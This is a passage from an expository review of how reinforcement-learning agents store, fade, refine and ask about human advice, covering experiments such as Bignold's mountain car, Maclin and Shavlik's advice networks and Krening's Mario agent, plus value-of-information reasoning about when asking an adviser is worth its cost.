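Bignold and colleagues used mountain car to test the effect of trusting advice less. In this task, the agent loses a point for every step, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. They compared an agent with no adviser, one that stored its advice and always followed it, and one that stored its advice but used probabilistic policy reuse to follow it less and less often. Both advised agents had the "realistic" simulated adviser, which is right about 95% of the time.

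Both advised agents did better than the unadvised one from the start. The agent that always followed its advice then got worse as it stored more wrong recommendations, until it could no longer build enough momentum to leave the valley. The agent whose advice faded kept outperforming the other two.

A very small number of errors probably caused this failure. The task had 400 states, and if the agent stored about 255 recommendations, as the one with fading advice did, only about 13 of them would have been wrong.

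Fading works here because the advice affects only which action the agent takes. The agent still updates its action values from the rewards, so it learns how good the recommended action is while following the advice. When the advice fades, the agent can choose something better. This repairs the agent's policy but leaves the wrong condition in the stored advice.

The starting values probably helped too. Bignold and colleagues set all action values to zero at the start, which is optimistic in a task where every step loses a point. Actions the agent has tried soon have negative values, so it has a reason to try others as soon as the advice lets it. Where rewards are mostly positive, zero is not optimistic, and an agent could keep following mediocre advice without trying alternatives.

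Fading gave worse results with a poor adviser. The "pessimistic" simulated user gave advice on 24% of steps and was right only 47% of the time. With this adviser, an agent that stored advice did worse than one that used each recommendation once and then discarded it. The agent that discarded advice followed a wrong recommendation on about 12% of its steps. In states with stored advice, the agent that kept it initially followed it 80% of the time. The advice was wrong in 53% of those states, so the agent initially followed wrong advice there about 42% of the time.

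The experiment's rules made this worse, because the simulated user could not correct advice it had already given for a state. A person watching the car fail would probably object. Even so, the result shows that fading doesn't make it safe to store just any advice. The agent received only 63 recommendations on average, and about 33 wrong ones were enough to put it behind.

Bignold and colleagues suspect that slow fading is also why advice limited to the bottom of the valley left agents worse off than no advice. They had designed this advice to be optimal in the states it covered, so a wrong condition is not an obvious explanation. Perhaps the agents learned too little about the alternatives while following it. If the researchers are right, somebody has to set the speed of fading before knowing how good the advice will be, even though good advice should fade more slowly than bad advice. Liang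 and Cruz's encoder agents also declined on one task after a good start, although their advice faded too.

### When the advice is part of the reward

Judgements cause a further problem. Agents often treat praise as extra reward, so the results used to test the advice already include it.

Suppose the adviser praises one right turn, and the car stores this as a bonus of 10 points for turning right whenever its right side is clear. Driving earns it at most 5 points per step, at top speed. In a large open space, it could therefore earn more by turning in circles than by driving well. More experience would not correct this, because circling does earn the most points.

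A mathematical remedy is to construct the extra rewards so that they cancel out whenever the agent returns to a state. The car would then gain nothing by going around in circles. Ordinary praise doesn't have this form, so Bignold and colleagues let stored judgements fade along with stored recommendations, until only the task's own reward is left.

The realistic judge was right only 48% of the time, yet the agent that stored the judgements learned faster than an unadvised agent. The agent that used each judgement only once never found the best solution. When the judge was right 24% of the time, neither advised agent could solve the task.

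### Advice inside a neural network

An agent can also put the advice in a form that learning can change. Maclin and Shavlik did this with a neural network that estimates the value of each action. As Nandivada explains, a compiler turns each piece of advice into additional hidden units between the network's inputs (the sensor readings) and its outputs (the action values). For advice with several steps, such as moving east and then north, it also adds units that track which step the agent has reached. Training then continues as before, adjusting the new connections along with the old ones.

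A single unit is enough to show how this could repair a condition. Let *L* and *R* be 1 when the left and right sensors detect something and 0 otherwise. The rule "if the left sensor detects something, turn right" could become a unit with the activation

*h* = σ(4*L* − 2),

which is 0.88 when there is something on the left and 0.12 when there isn't. The network adds *v* × *h* to the value of turning right, where *v* is a positive weight.

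If the car crashes in a corridor, training lowers the value of turning right there. It can do this by reducing *v*, which weakens the advice everywhere, or by giving the right sensor a negative weight in *h*, which narrows the condition. Standard training does some of both. But it changes a sensor's weight only in states where that sensor detects something. Later successes in open space can therefore raise *v* again without affecting the weight of the right sensor. If that weight reaches −4, the activation becomes

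*h* = σ(4*L* − 4*R* − 2),

which is still 0.88 with an obstacle on the left only but falls to 0.12 in the corridor. The network has learned the exception, although nobody told it to look for one.

For Maclin and Shavlik's video game, Nandivada gives averages for what the agents did as well as for their total reward:

| Advice | Total reinforcement | Enemies captured | Rewards collected | Actions before the game ended |
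|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| Escaping when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

Two of the rows show that effects specific to the advice lasted through training. Agents told how to eliminate enemies captured the most, and agents told how to escape survived the longest. But all four sets of advice were helpful, so these figures show little about how quickly training would repair a harmful condition. Nandivada says the method is also meant to "wash out" poor advice.

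Maclin and Shavlik report in *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* that advice helped at whatever stage of training the agent received it. Agents advised after 0, 1,000 or 2,000 episodes ended up with about the same reward, so an adviser could wait to see what the agent gets wrong.

Later work by the same research group kept the idea but replaced the neural network with a different learning method. Torrey, Walker and colleagues turned what an agent had learned in one task into advice for a related one, with a person specifying which parts of the two tasks corresponded. The learner can refine or discard this advice based on its own experience.

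A repaired condition is hard for a person to read in a network. In the example above, one weight clearly belongs to the right sensor, but a real network would spread the exception over many connections. The adviser might see that the car no longer turns right in corridors but not know where else its behaviour has changed.

### Finding out where to jump

Krening and colleagues designed their *Mario* agent to learn from experience when the advice applies. For each position of the object, the agent tries the advised action a set number of times. The program adds an artificial value of 2,000, more than Mario could ever earn, to the advised action, so the agent chooses it except when exploring at random. Meanwhile, the program updates the real action values from the rewards. After the set number of tries, it removes the artificial value, and the agent chooses using the values it has learned.

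This procedure also settles conflicts between pieces of advice without the adviser having to say which takes priority. In one example, Mario is near a coin and an enemy. The adviser has recommended walking right towards coins but warned against walking right into enemies. A warning counts as −2,000 and the recommendation cancels it out, so walking right starts at 0, above walking left at −2,000. The learned value of walking right is −40, because the injury matters much more than the coin, while that of walking left is only −1.

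To test the method, Krening and colleagues trained five agents, each on one participant's survey answers, plus one agent without advice and one on advice that an author had deliberately made harmful. They averaged the results over 100 runs. After 400 trials of learning, the agent with the best human advice about chasms fell into 16% of them. The agents with harmful advice or none both fell into 34%, so by then the harmful advice was no worse than having no advice. The 16% comes from the best of the five participants, so a typical adviser shouldn't expect to match it.

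The agent also learned when good advice applies. It was told to jump quickly to the right when it met a Goomba (a common enemy in the game). The advice didn't specify the Goomba's position, but the agent learned that the jump works when the Goomba is to the right at a medium distance. Jumping hurt Mario when the Goomba was directly overhead.

Mediocre advice could be harder to recover from than harmful advice. For a coin above and to the right of Mario, harmful advice quickly acquired a negative value, so most alternatives looked better, whereas mediocre advice acquired a positive value that few alternatives could beat. A slightly wrong condition may therefore last longer than a badly wrong one.

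Learning from experience also takes many tries. The agent registers coins only in the eight squares around Mario, and what it learns about one square doesn't carry over to the others, so at 25 tries per square, one remark about coins takes 200 tries. The agent also never learned to handle chasms perfectly, partly because its state doesn't include Mario's speed. A jump that clears a chasm from a run may fall short from a walk, so the agent can only learn whether jumping is worthwhile on average.

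One result of the experiment also favours asking advisers for warnings as well as recommendations. Agents that used both earned about twice as much reward as agents that used only recommendations, even though the latter could have learned from experience what to avoid.

Counting tries separately for each state has an advantage over fading all advice on a fixed schedule, which can remove advice from states the agent has hardly visited. Krening and colleagues' agent keeps using advice in an unfamiliar state until it has enough results from that state. But if the advice is wrong there, the agent will keep repeating the mistake until it has used up its tries.

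### Rewriting the condition in words

Action values and network weights don't give the adviser a revised rule to check. In the early 1990s, researchers on theory refinement, which uses examples to repair a program's rules, addressed this by combining numerical adjustments with changes to the rules themselves. One approach adjusted the certainty assigned to each rule and added new rules only when that wasn't enough.

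Some of the 2026 memory systems for language models treat written lessons similarly. Feng, Ye and colleagues' system ranks lessons partly by past usefulness, so a lesson that often fails gradually loses influence in every situation. *Remembering Is Not Enough* comes closer to narrowing a lesson's condition, because its model bases the written condition on the situations in which a memory helped.

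These systems need to determine whether the lesson caused the result. In the experiment from *Beyond Self-Reflection*, the agent still succeeded in many of the runs with a wrong lesson, and a system that only counted successes would credit the lesson with all of them. Only a comparison with runs without the lesson reveals the harm, and an agent that always follows its stored lessons never makes that comparison.

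### Rare, late and costly failures

An agent can't learn from failures it hasn't seen. If advice fails in one use out of 20, the agent needs 59 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, and one failure isn't enough to show which feature caused it. Fading advice may run out before the agent meets a rare state often enough to learn from it. If Bignold and colleagues' advice lapses after 16 episodes of at most 3,000 steps each, a state that comes up once in 10,000 steps will occur at most about five times before then.

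Reward can also arrive too late to show which action was wrong. Papudesi and Huber (2003), in *Learning from Reinforcement and Advice Using Composite Reward Functions*, note that reinforcement learning performs worse when feedback is sparse or rewards are far apart in time. In Bignold and colleagues' version of mountain car, for example, each reward counts for 10% less than the one a step earlier. If the car is 100 steps from the top, a mistake that adds ten steps changes the action's value by less than 0.0002. A simulator can repeat the task thousands of times until such differences emerge, but a person training a robot can't repeat it that often.

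The simulated car can also crash without lasting harm. It loses 100 points, then the program moves it to a safe position and it carries on. The worked example needed three crashes to reveal the corridor exception, and an agent that tried the advice 25 times in each state could need far more. Even one such failure would be unacceptable for a real car, or for a language-model assistant that applies "stop asking" to a large payment. Learning from an adviser's objections is safer. With ripple-down rules, for instance, the adviser can see the action before the car takes it and correct the agent without a crash, but someone has to be watching.

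Much of the advice people give comes with no reward signal. If an assistant puts emojis in a team email that the boss also reads, the boss may be irritated but never mention it, and the user may never find out. An assistant that treated the lack of complaints as success would become more confident in the wrong condition each time.

Even a frequent and accurate reward may not measure what the adviser cares about. If the simulated car learns to ignore its advice wherever staying close to an obstacle earns more points, it has corrected an over-broad condition as judged by reward. A cautious instructor, however, would think it had unlearned the lesson. Papudesi and Huber combine the adviser's feedback with the environment's reward so that the policy also reflects the adviser's preferences. This gives the agent evidence about both reward and preferences, but the adviser must again supply some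 of that evidence.

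## When a question is worth its cost

An adviser can supply evidence that rewards leave out, but this takes time, and there is no agreement on how much time is worth spending to learn more accurately when the advice applies. Someone training a real car would gladly answer a question to prevent a crash, while someone whose assistant interrupts every few minutes may prefer that it guess and occasionally be wrong. Both can be reasonable, because the value of an answer depends on how likely the advice is to apply, how bad each kind of mistake would be, and how many later decisions the answer settles.

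### The expected loss from guessing

Suppose the simulated car has stored "turn right" and meets a new state. Let *p* be the probability that the advice applies there, *H* the cost of over-application (the harm done) and *M* the cost of under-application (the help missed). If the agent applies the advice, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so it loses (1 − *p*)*H* on average. If it withholds the advice, it loses *pM* on average. An agent that doesn't ask should choose the smaller loss,

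*L* = min[(1 − *p*)*H*, *pM*].

A truthful answer removes this loss, so it is worth *L* for each use it settles. If it settles *n* equivalent uses, the agent should ask whenever the question costs less than *nL*.

If *p* = 0.7, *H* = 10 and *M* = 2, applying the advice loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, and withholding it loses 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. The agent should therefore withhold the advice, even though it probably applies, unless a question costs less than 1.4. If the answer settles 20 equivalent uses, the limit rises to 28. These costs must be in the same unit, so someone has to decide how many points of reward a minute of the adviser's time is worth.

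Advisers also make mistakes. If their answers are right 90% of the time, an agent that follows them withholds good advice in 7% of cases and applies bad advice in 3%. It loses 0.07 × 2 + 0.03 × 10 = 0.44 per use on average, so the gain from asking falls from 1.4 to 0.96. Below an accuracy of about 68%, asking gains nothing, because the agent would do at least as well by always withholding the advice. Reusing an answer also multiplies the loss from an error, so an agent that applies one wrong "yes" 20 times loses 200.

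The next table keeps *p* at 0.7 and *M* at 2, and changes only the cost of over-application:

| Cost of over-application | Loss if applied | Loss if withheld | Best choice without asking | Value of a truthful answer, per use | Value if answers are 90% right, per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | Apply | 0.3 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.4 | Withhold | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 1.4 | Withhold | 1.4 | 0 |

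When applying the advice too widely does little harm, the agent should try it, as the *Mario* agent did, and ask only if asking has almost no downside. In the last row, the stakes are a hundred times higher, but surprisingly a truthful answer is no more valuable, because the agent can already avoid the harm by not applying the advice. Asking is pointless if a "yes" is right 90% of the time, because that isn't reliable enough to act on at those stakes.

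That conclusion assumes that withholding the advice is safe and doesn't involve asking a question. But an assistant told to "stop asking" withholds the advice by asking for confirmation, so withholding it when it applies causes one unnecessary interruption. If a wrong payment is as bad as 1,000 interruptions, then even at *p* = 0.99 going ahead does as much harm on average as 10 interruptions, while confirming does less harm than one.

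This is a simple case of a general calculation called the value of information, which *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to work by Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. The agent estimates how much each possible question would improve its decision, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the question with the highest result. If no result is positive, the agent acts.

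### Asking about groups of states

An adviser who can't put a price on each question can set a budget instead. Odom and Natarajan (2016), in *Active Advice Seeking for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a learner a fixed number of questions and let it pick the groups of states to ask about. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations, so this learner starts with more than advice. It then works as follows:

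1. It sorts the states into groups with *k*-means, according to which actions the demonstrator took in them.
2. It measures its uncertainty in each state by combining two entropies, one for the demonstrator's actions and one for its own current policy.
3. It asks about the group with the highest uncertainty.
4. The expert names actions to prefer and actions to avoid throughout that group. The learner updates its policy and returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

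In the driving example, the learner asks what to do at yellow lights in general, rather than at one particular junction. The expert can recommend braking and warn against accelerating, but leave out steering because the driver may be about to turn.

Odom and Natarajan tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 100 trials of each: a small grid with obstacles, a sailing task and the traffic lights at two junctions. They also tested it on a drone that had to pass three waypoints. The demonstrations contained systematic mistakes. In the simulated tasks, advice about groups of states improved the policy faster than advice about single states or randomly chosen ones. For the drone, they compared the method only with learning from demonstrations, and the method did better.

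Each answer applies to a whole group of states, so the group acts as the condition, and the learner chooses it before the expert answers. In the grid and sailing tasks, more than 90% of states needed the same action as most of their group. For the traffic lights, only 70% did, so an answer could be applied to many states that needed a different action. Performance fell in the grid and sailing tasks when the researchers deliberately moved states into the wrong groups.

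Ranking groups by uncertainty also differs from ranking them by expected loss. With losses of 10 and 2, a truthful answer is worth most, 1.67 per use, at *p* = 10/12 (about 0.83), where applying and withholding the advice have the same expected loss. At *p* = 0.5, where uncertainty is highest, it is worth only 1. An answer about a larger group also settles more uses, but Odom and Natarajan define a group's uncertainty as the average over its states, so a group of three can outrank a group of thirty. Their printed algorithm adds up the uncertainties instead, which is closer to the expected-loss rule.

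They conclude that fewer questions save the expert significant time. But their expert was a program that never made mistakes, and they did not time anyone. A person may need much longer to think about thirty states than about one.

### A thousand pieces of advice

The teacher can also hold the budget. In *Teaching on a Budget*, Torrey and Taylor (2013) had a trained program advise a beginner at most 1,000 times in Pac-Man, about half the number of steps in one well-played game, and at most 100 times in mountain car. They compared four ways to spend the budget:

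- **Early advising** uses all the advice in the first states that the student meets.
- **Importance advising** waits for states where the gap between the best and worst action values exceeds a threshold.
- **Mistake correcting** has the student announce its next action, and the teacher speaks only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- **Predictive advising** does the same, except that the teacher predicts the student's action from its recent behaviour.

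The gap between action values measures how much the student could lose by making a mistake, and the announced action shows whether the student is about to make one. Mistake correcting uses both, as the expected-loss rule would.

In Pac-Man, mistake correcting consistently did better than importance advising. With one pair of programs, giving all 1,000 pieces of advice at the start was not significantly better than giving none, while the other three methods helped. The most effective mistake-correcting teacher for that pair spread its advice over about 100 games. The differences were smaller in mountain car, where wrong moves matter less.

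These results slightly overstate how well the methods that use a threshold work, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pair of programs and reported the best one, which a teacher would not know in advance. Each piece of advice was a single action, so the experiment shows that timing affects how useful an action is, but doesn't measure the value of a condition.

### What it costs a person to answer

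Programs can treat every question as costing one unit because they don't get tired. Planners that use more realistic costs often have to guess them. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) sets the cost at 20 for asking for a preference, 80 for having a person do the task, and 50 to 200 for teaching the robot a skill, depending on the teacher. Rosman and Ramamoorthy, in *Giving Advice to Agents with Hidden Goals*, consider the reverse, where a machine advises a lost visitor. They use one constant cost, which could represent the expense of sending a robot or the visitor's annoyance.

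Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, compared the effort required by three ways of asking ten adults with paralysis how a kitchen robot should behave. A questionnaire took an average of 4 minutes 10 seconds, and free comments on videos of the robot took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The third method, choosing between pairs of robot settings, was by far the most tiring, and participants completed only about 41 of the 153 pairs within the 30-minute limit. Participants rated commenting as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, even though it took two minutes longer, so time alone is an incomplete measure of effort.

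Choosing between options can still be easier than demonstrating a task. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), one group rated the physical demand of answering a robot's preference questions at 3.8, while another rated the physical demand of correcting a robot by moving it by hand at 31.7. The study found no evidence that the questions took more mental effort. Each group had only 12 people.

A question can also save the adviser from working out what the agent needs to be told. In *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), 18 people taught a household robot about personal belongings, such as whose mug was whose. They either decided what to teach, answered questions after tidying up, or answered them through smart glasses while tidying. Overall workload did not differ significantly, but people spent less effort keeping track of what the robot hadn't learned when it asked questions. Questions during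 the task also spared them from recalling the situation later, though some complained of interruptions. Eleven of the 18 liked being asked during the task best.

Delays before a question can also annoy users. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), several users complained that the system took about 45 seconds to produce each question.

Another drawback of asking appears only after the person has answered. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an assistant, such as choosing a flat or booking a trip. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke one of the stated requirements.

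| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds spent reading the recommendation | 80.7 | 55.0 |
| Seconds spent evaluating it | 81.0 | 60.4 |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions therefore checked the recommendation less and accepted it more often, whether or not it was sound. They were also more likely to accept a fault in a part of the decision that a question had covered (60%) than in a part no question had covered (43%). Being asked about something seems to have reassured people that the assistant had handled it properly.

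Some of the increase in acceptance may have been justified, because people's answers made the recommendations fit their preferences better. The figure for time saved also excludes the time people spent answering. Even so, the finding matters for an agent that asks about conditions. If a question makes the adviser 13 percentage points more likely to let a mistake through, and the mistake loses 10, the question adds an expected loss of 1.3 each time the agent makes such a mistake. In the first worked example, that would cancel nearly all of the 1.4 gained by asking.

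### Why counting interactions misleads

Experiments on persistent advice usually report the number of interactions. Bignold and colleagues, for example, compare two rules with 254 single recommendations. This count measures the adviser's effort well only if every interaction takes about the same effort. A rule saves time only if the adviser can give it in less time than all the single recommendations it replaces would take together, and by a rough estimate those two rules may not have saved any time.

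Shankar and colleagues' timings show how much counting interactions can exaggerate the time saved. If the free comments count as one interaction, they replaced 153 comparisons. At the participants' pace, those comparisons would have taken about 112 minutes, or 18 times as long as the comments, so the saving is still large but far smaller than 153 to one.

Counting questions also doesn't measure whether they were worth asking. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) gives each question a cost of one unit, plus up to one unit if it is hard to read and up to another if the agent could have avoided it, both as judged by a language model. Two annotators compared pairs of conversations between agents and simulated users. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators found the one with the higher cost more tiring in 75% of the cases where they had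 a preference. When the numbers differed, they found the conversation with more questions more tiring only 62.5% of the time. Needless questions bothered them more than long ones. But the annotators only read the conversations, and people who have to answer the questions may feel differently.

The benefit of a question varies just as widely. On telephone-support tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per conversation and scored 5.5 points higher than when it could not ask, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and scored 31.9 points higher. Across all the customer-service tasks, a limit of one question per conversation cut the attention that questions required by 73%, but preserved only 49% of the reward that questions added. Agents still kept 86% of their total reward because they already earned much of it without asking anything.

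*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) bases the cost of a question on the number of words exchanged, excluding the agent's first 100 and the user's first 50. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that ask the same person questions. They set separate costs for notifying the person, for the answer and for each period that a task remains unfinished. An agent can withdraw its question if it finds the answer itself. The value of answering one agent first depends on which others are waiting, so no ranking that considers each agent separately is always best.

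### When the agent misjudges *p*

The expected-loss rule needs *p*, which an agent that doesn't know the condition has little basis for estimating. If the car considers only conjunctions and gives them equal weight, any state that differs from the original in one sensor gets *p* = 0.5. A rear sensor that doesn't matter therefore gets the same *p* as a right sensor that warns of a wall.

Overconfidence is especially harmful. Suppose *p* is really 0.7, asking a question carries a loss of 1, and the two mistakes carry losses of 10 and 2, as before. An agent that estimates *p* at 0.95 expects to lose only 0.5 by applying the advice, so it doesn't ask. It actually loses 3 per use on average, when asking would have limited the loss to 1. An agent that underestimates *p* at 0.4 also doesn't ask, but it doesn't apply the advice either, so it loses only 1.4 on average.

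There is some evidence that poor estimates can make a careful calculation worse than a simple limit. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of the value-of-information method that compared each question's estimated information gain with a threshold. It didn't reduce the demand on attention, and its questions were less useful than those of agents with no limit. In a follow-up with three GPT models, it did worse than a simple limit even when both asked equally often. The researchers acknowledge that a better-tuned version might do better. Torrey and Taylor found something similar when their teacher had to predict the student's mistakes. Predictive advising worked well when about 80% or more of the predictions were right, but for one pair of programs only 61% were, and predictive advising did slightly worse than considering importance alone. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that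 the agent knows the probabilities or has estimates of them.

One reply is that the agent often needs only a rough estimate of *p*. If a question costs 1 and settles a single use, asking is worthwhile for any *p* between 0.5 and 0.9. If it settles 20 uses, the range widens to between 0.025 and 0.995, so almost any estimate leads to the right decision. This strongly favors asking early about advice that the agent will use often. But the agent must also know that the 20 uses are equivalent, which requires knowing which features matter. If it wrongly treats a "yes" in open space as settling the corridors too, it overestimates *n*, the number of uses the answer settles.

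The adviser can also help without estimating any probabilities, by telling the agent how disruptive interruptions are. In *LHAW* (2026), an agent told its user was a busy executive gained more from each question than one told it could ask a supervisor whenever it lacked information. But it completed less of the work, scoring 56% against 64.9%. An adviser who exaggerates how busy they are will therefore get fewer interruptions and worse results.

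A more direct remedy is for the agent to check its estimates by occasionally asking when they imply that it doesn't need to. Suppose it asks about ten separate uses for which it put *p* at 0.95. If the estimate is right, each question loses the agent 1 point and prevents an average loss of 0.5, so the ten checks waste 5 points. If *p* is really 0.7, each prevents an average loss of 3, so the checks save 20 points, and the agent will learn from about three answers of "no" that it has been overconfident. But an adviser who doesn't know about the checks will probably see them as needless questions, the kind that Zhang and colleagues' annotators found most tiring.
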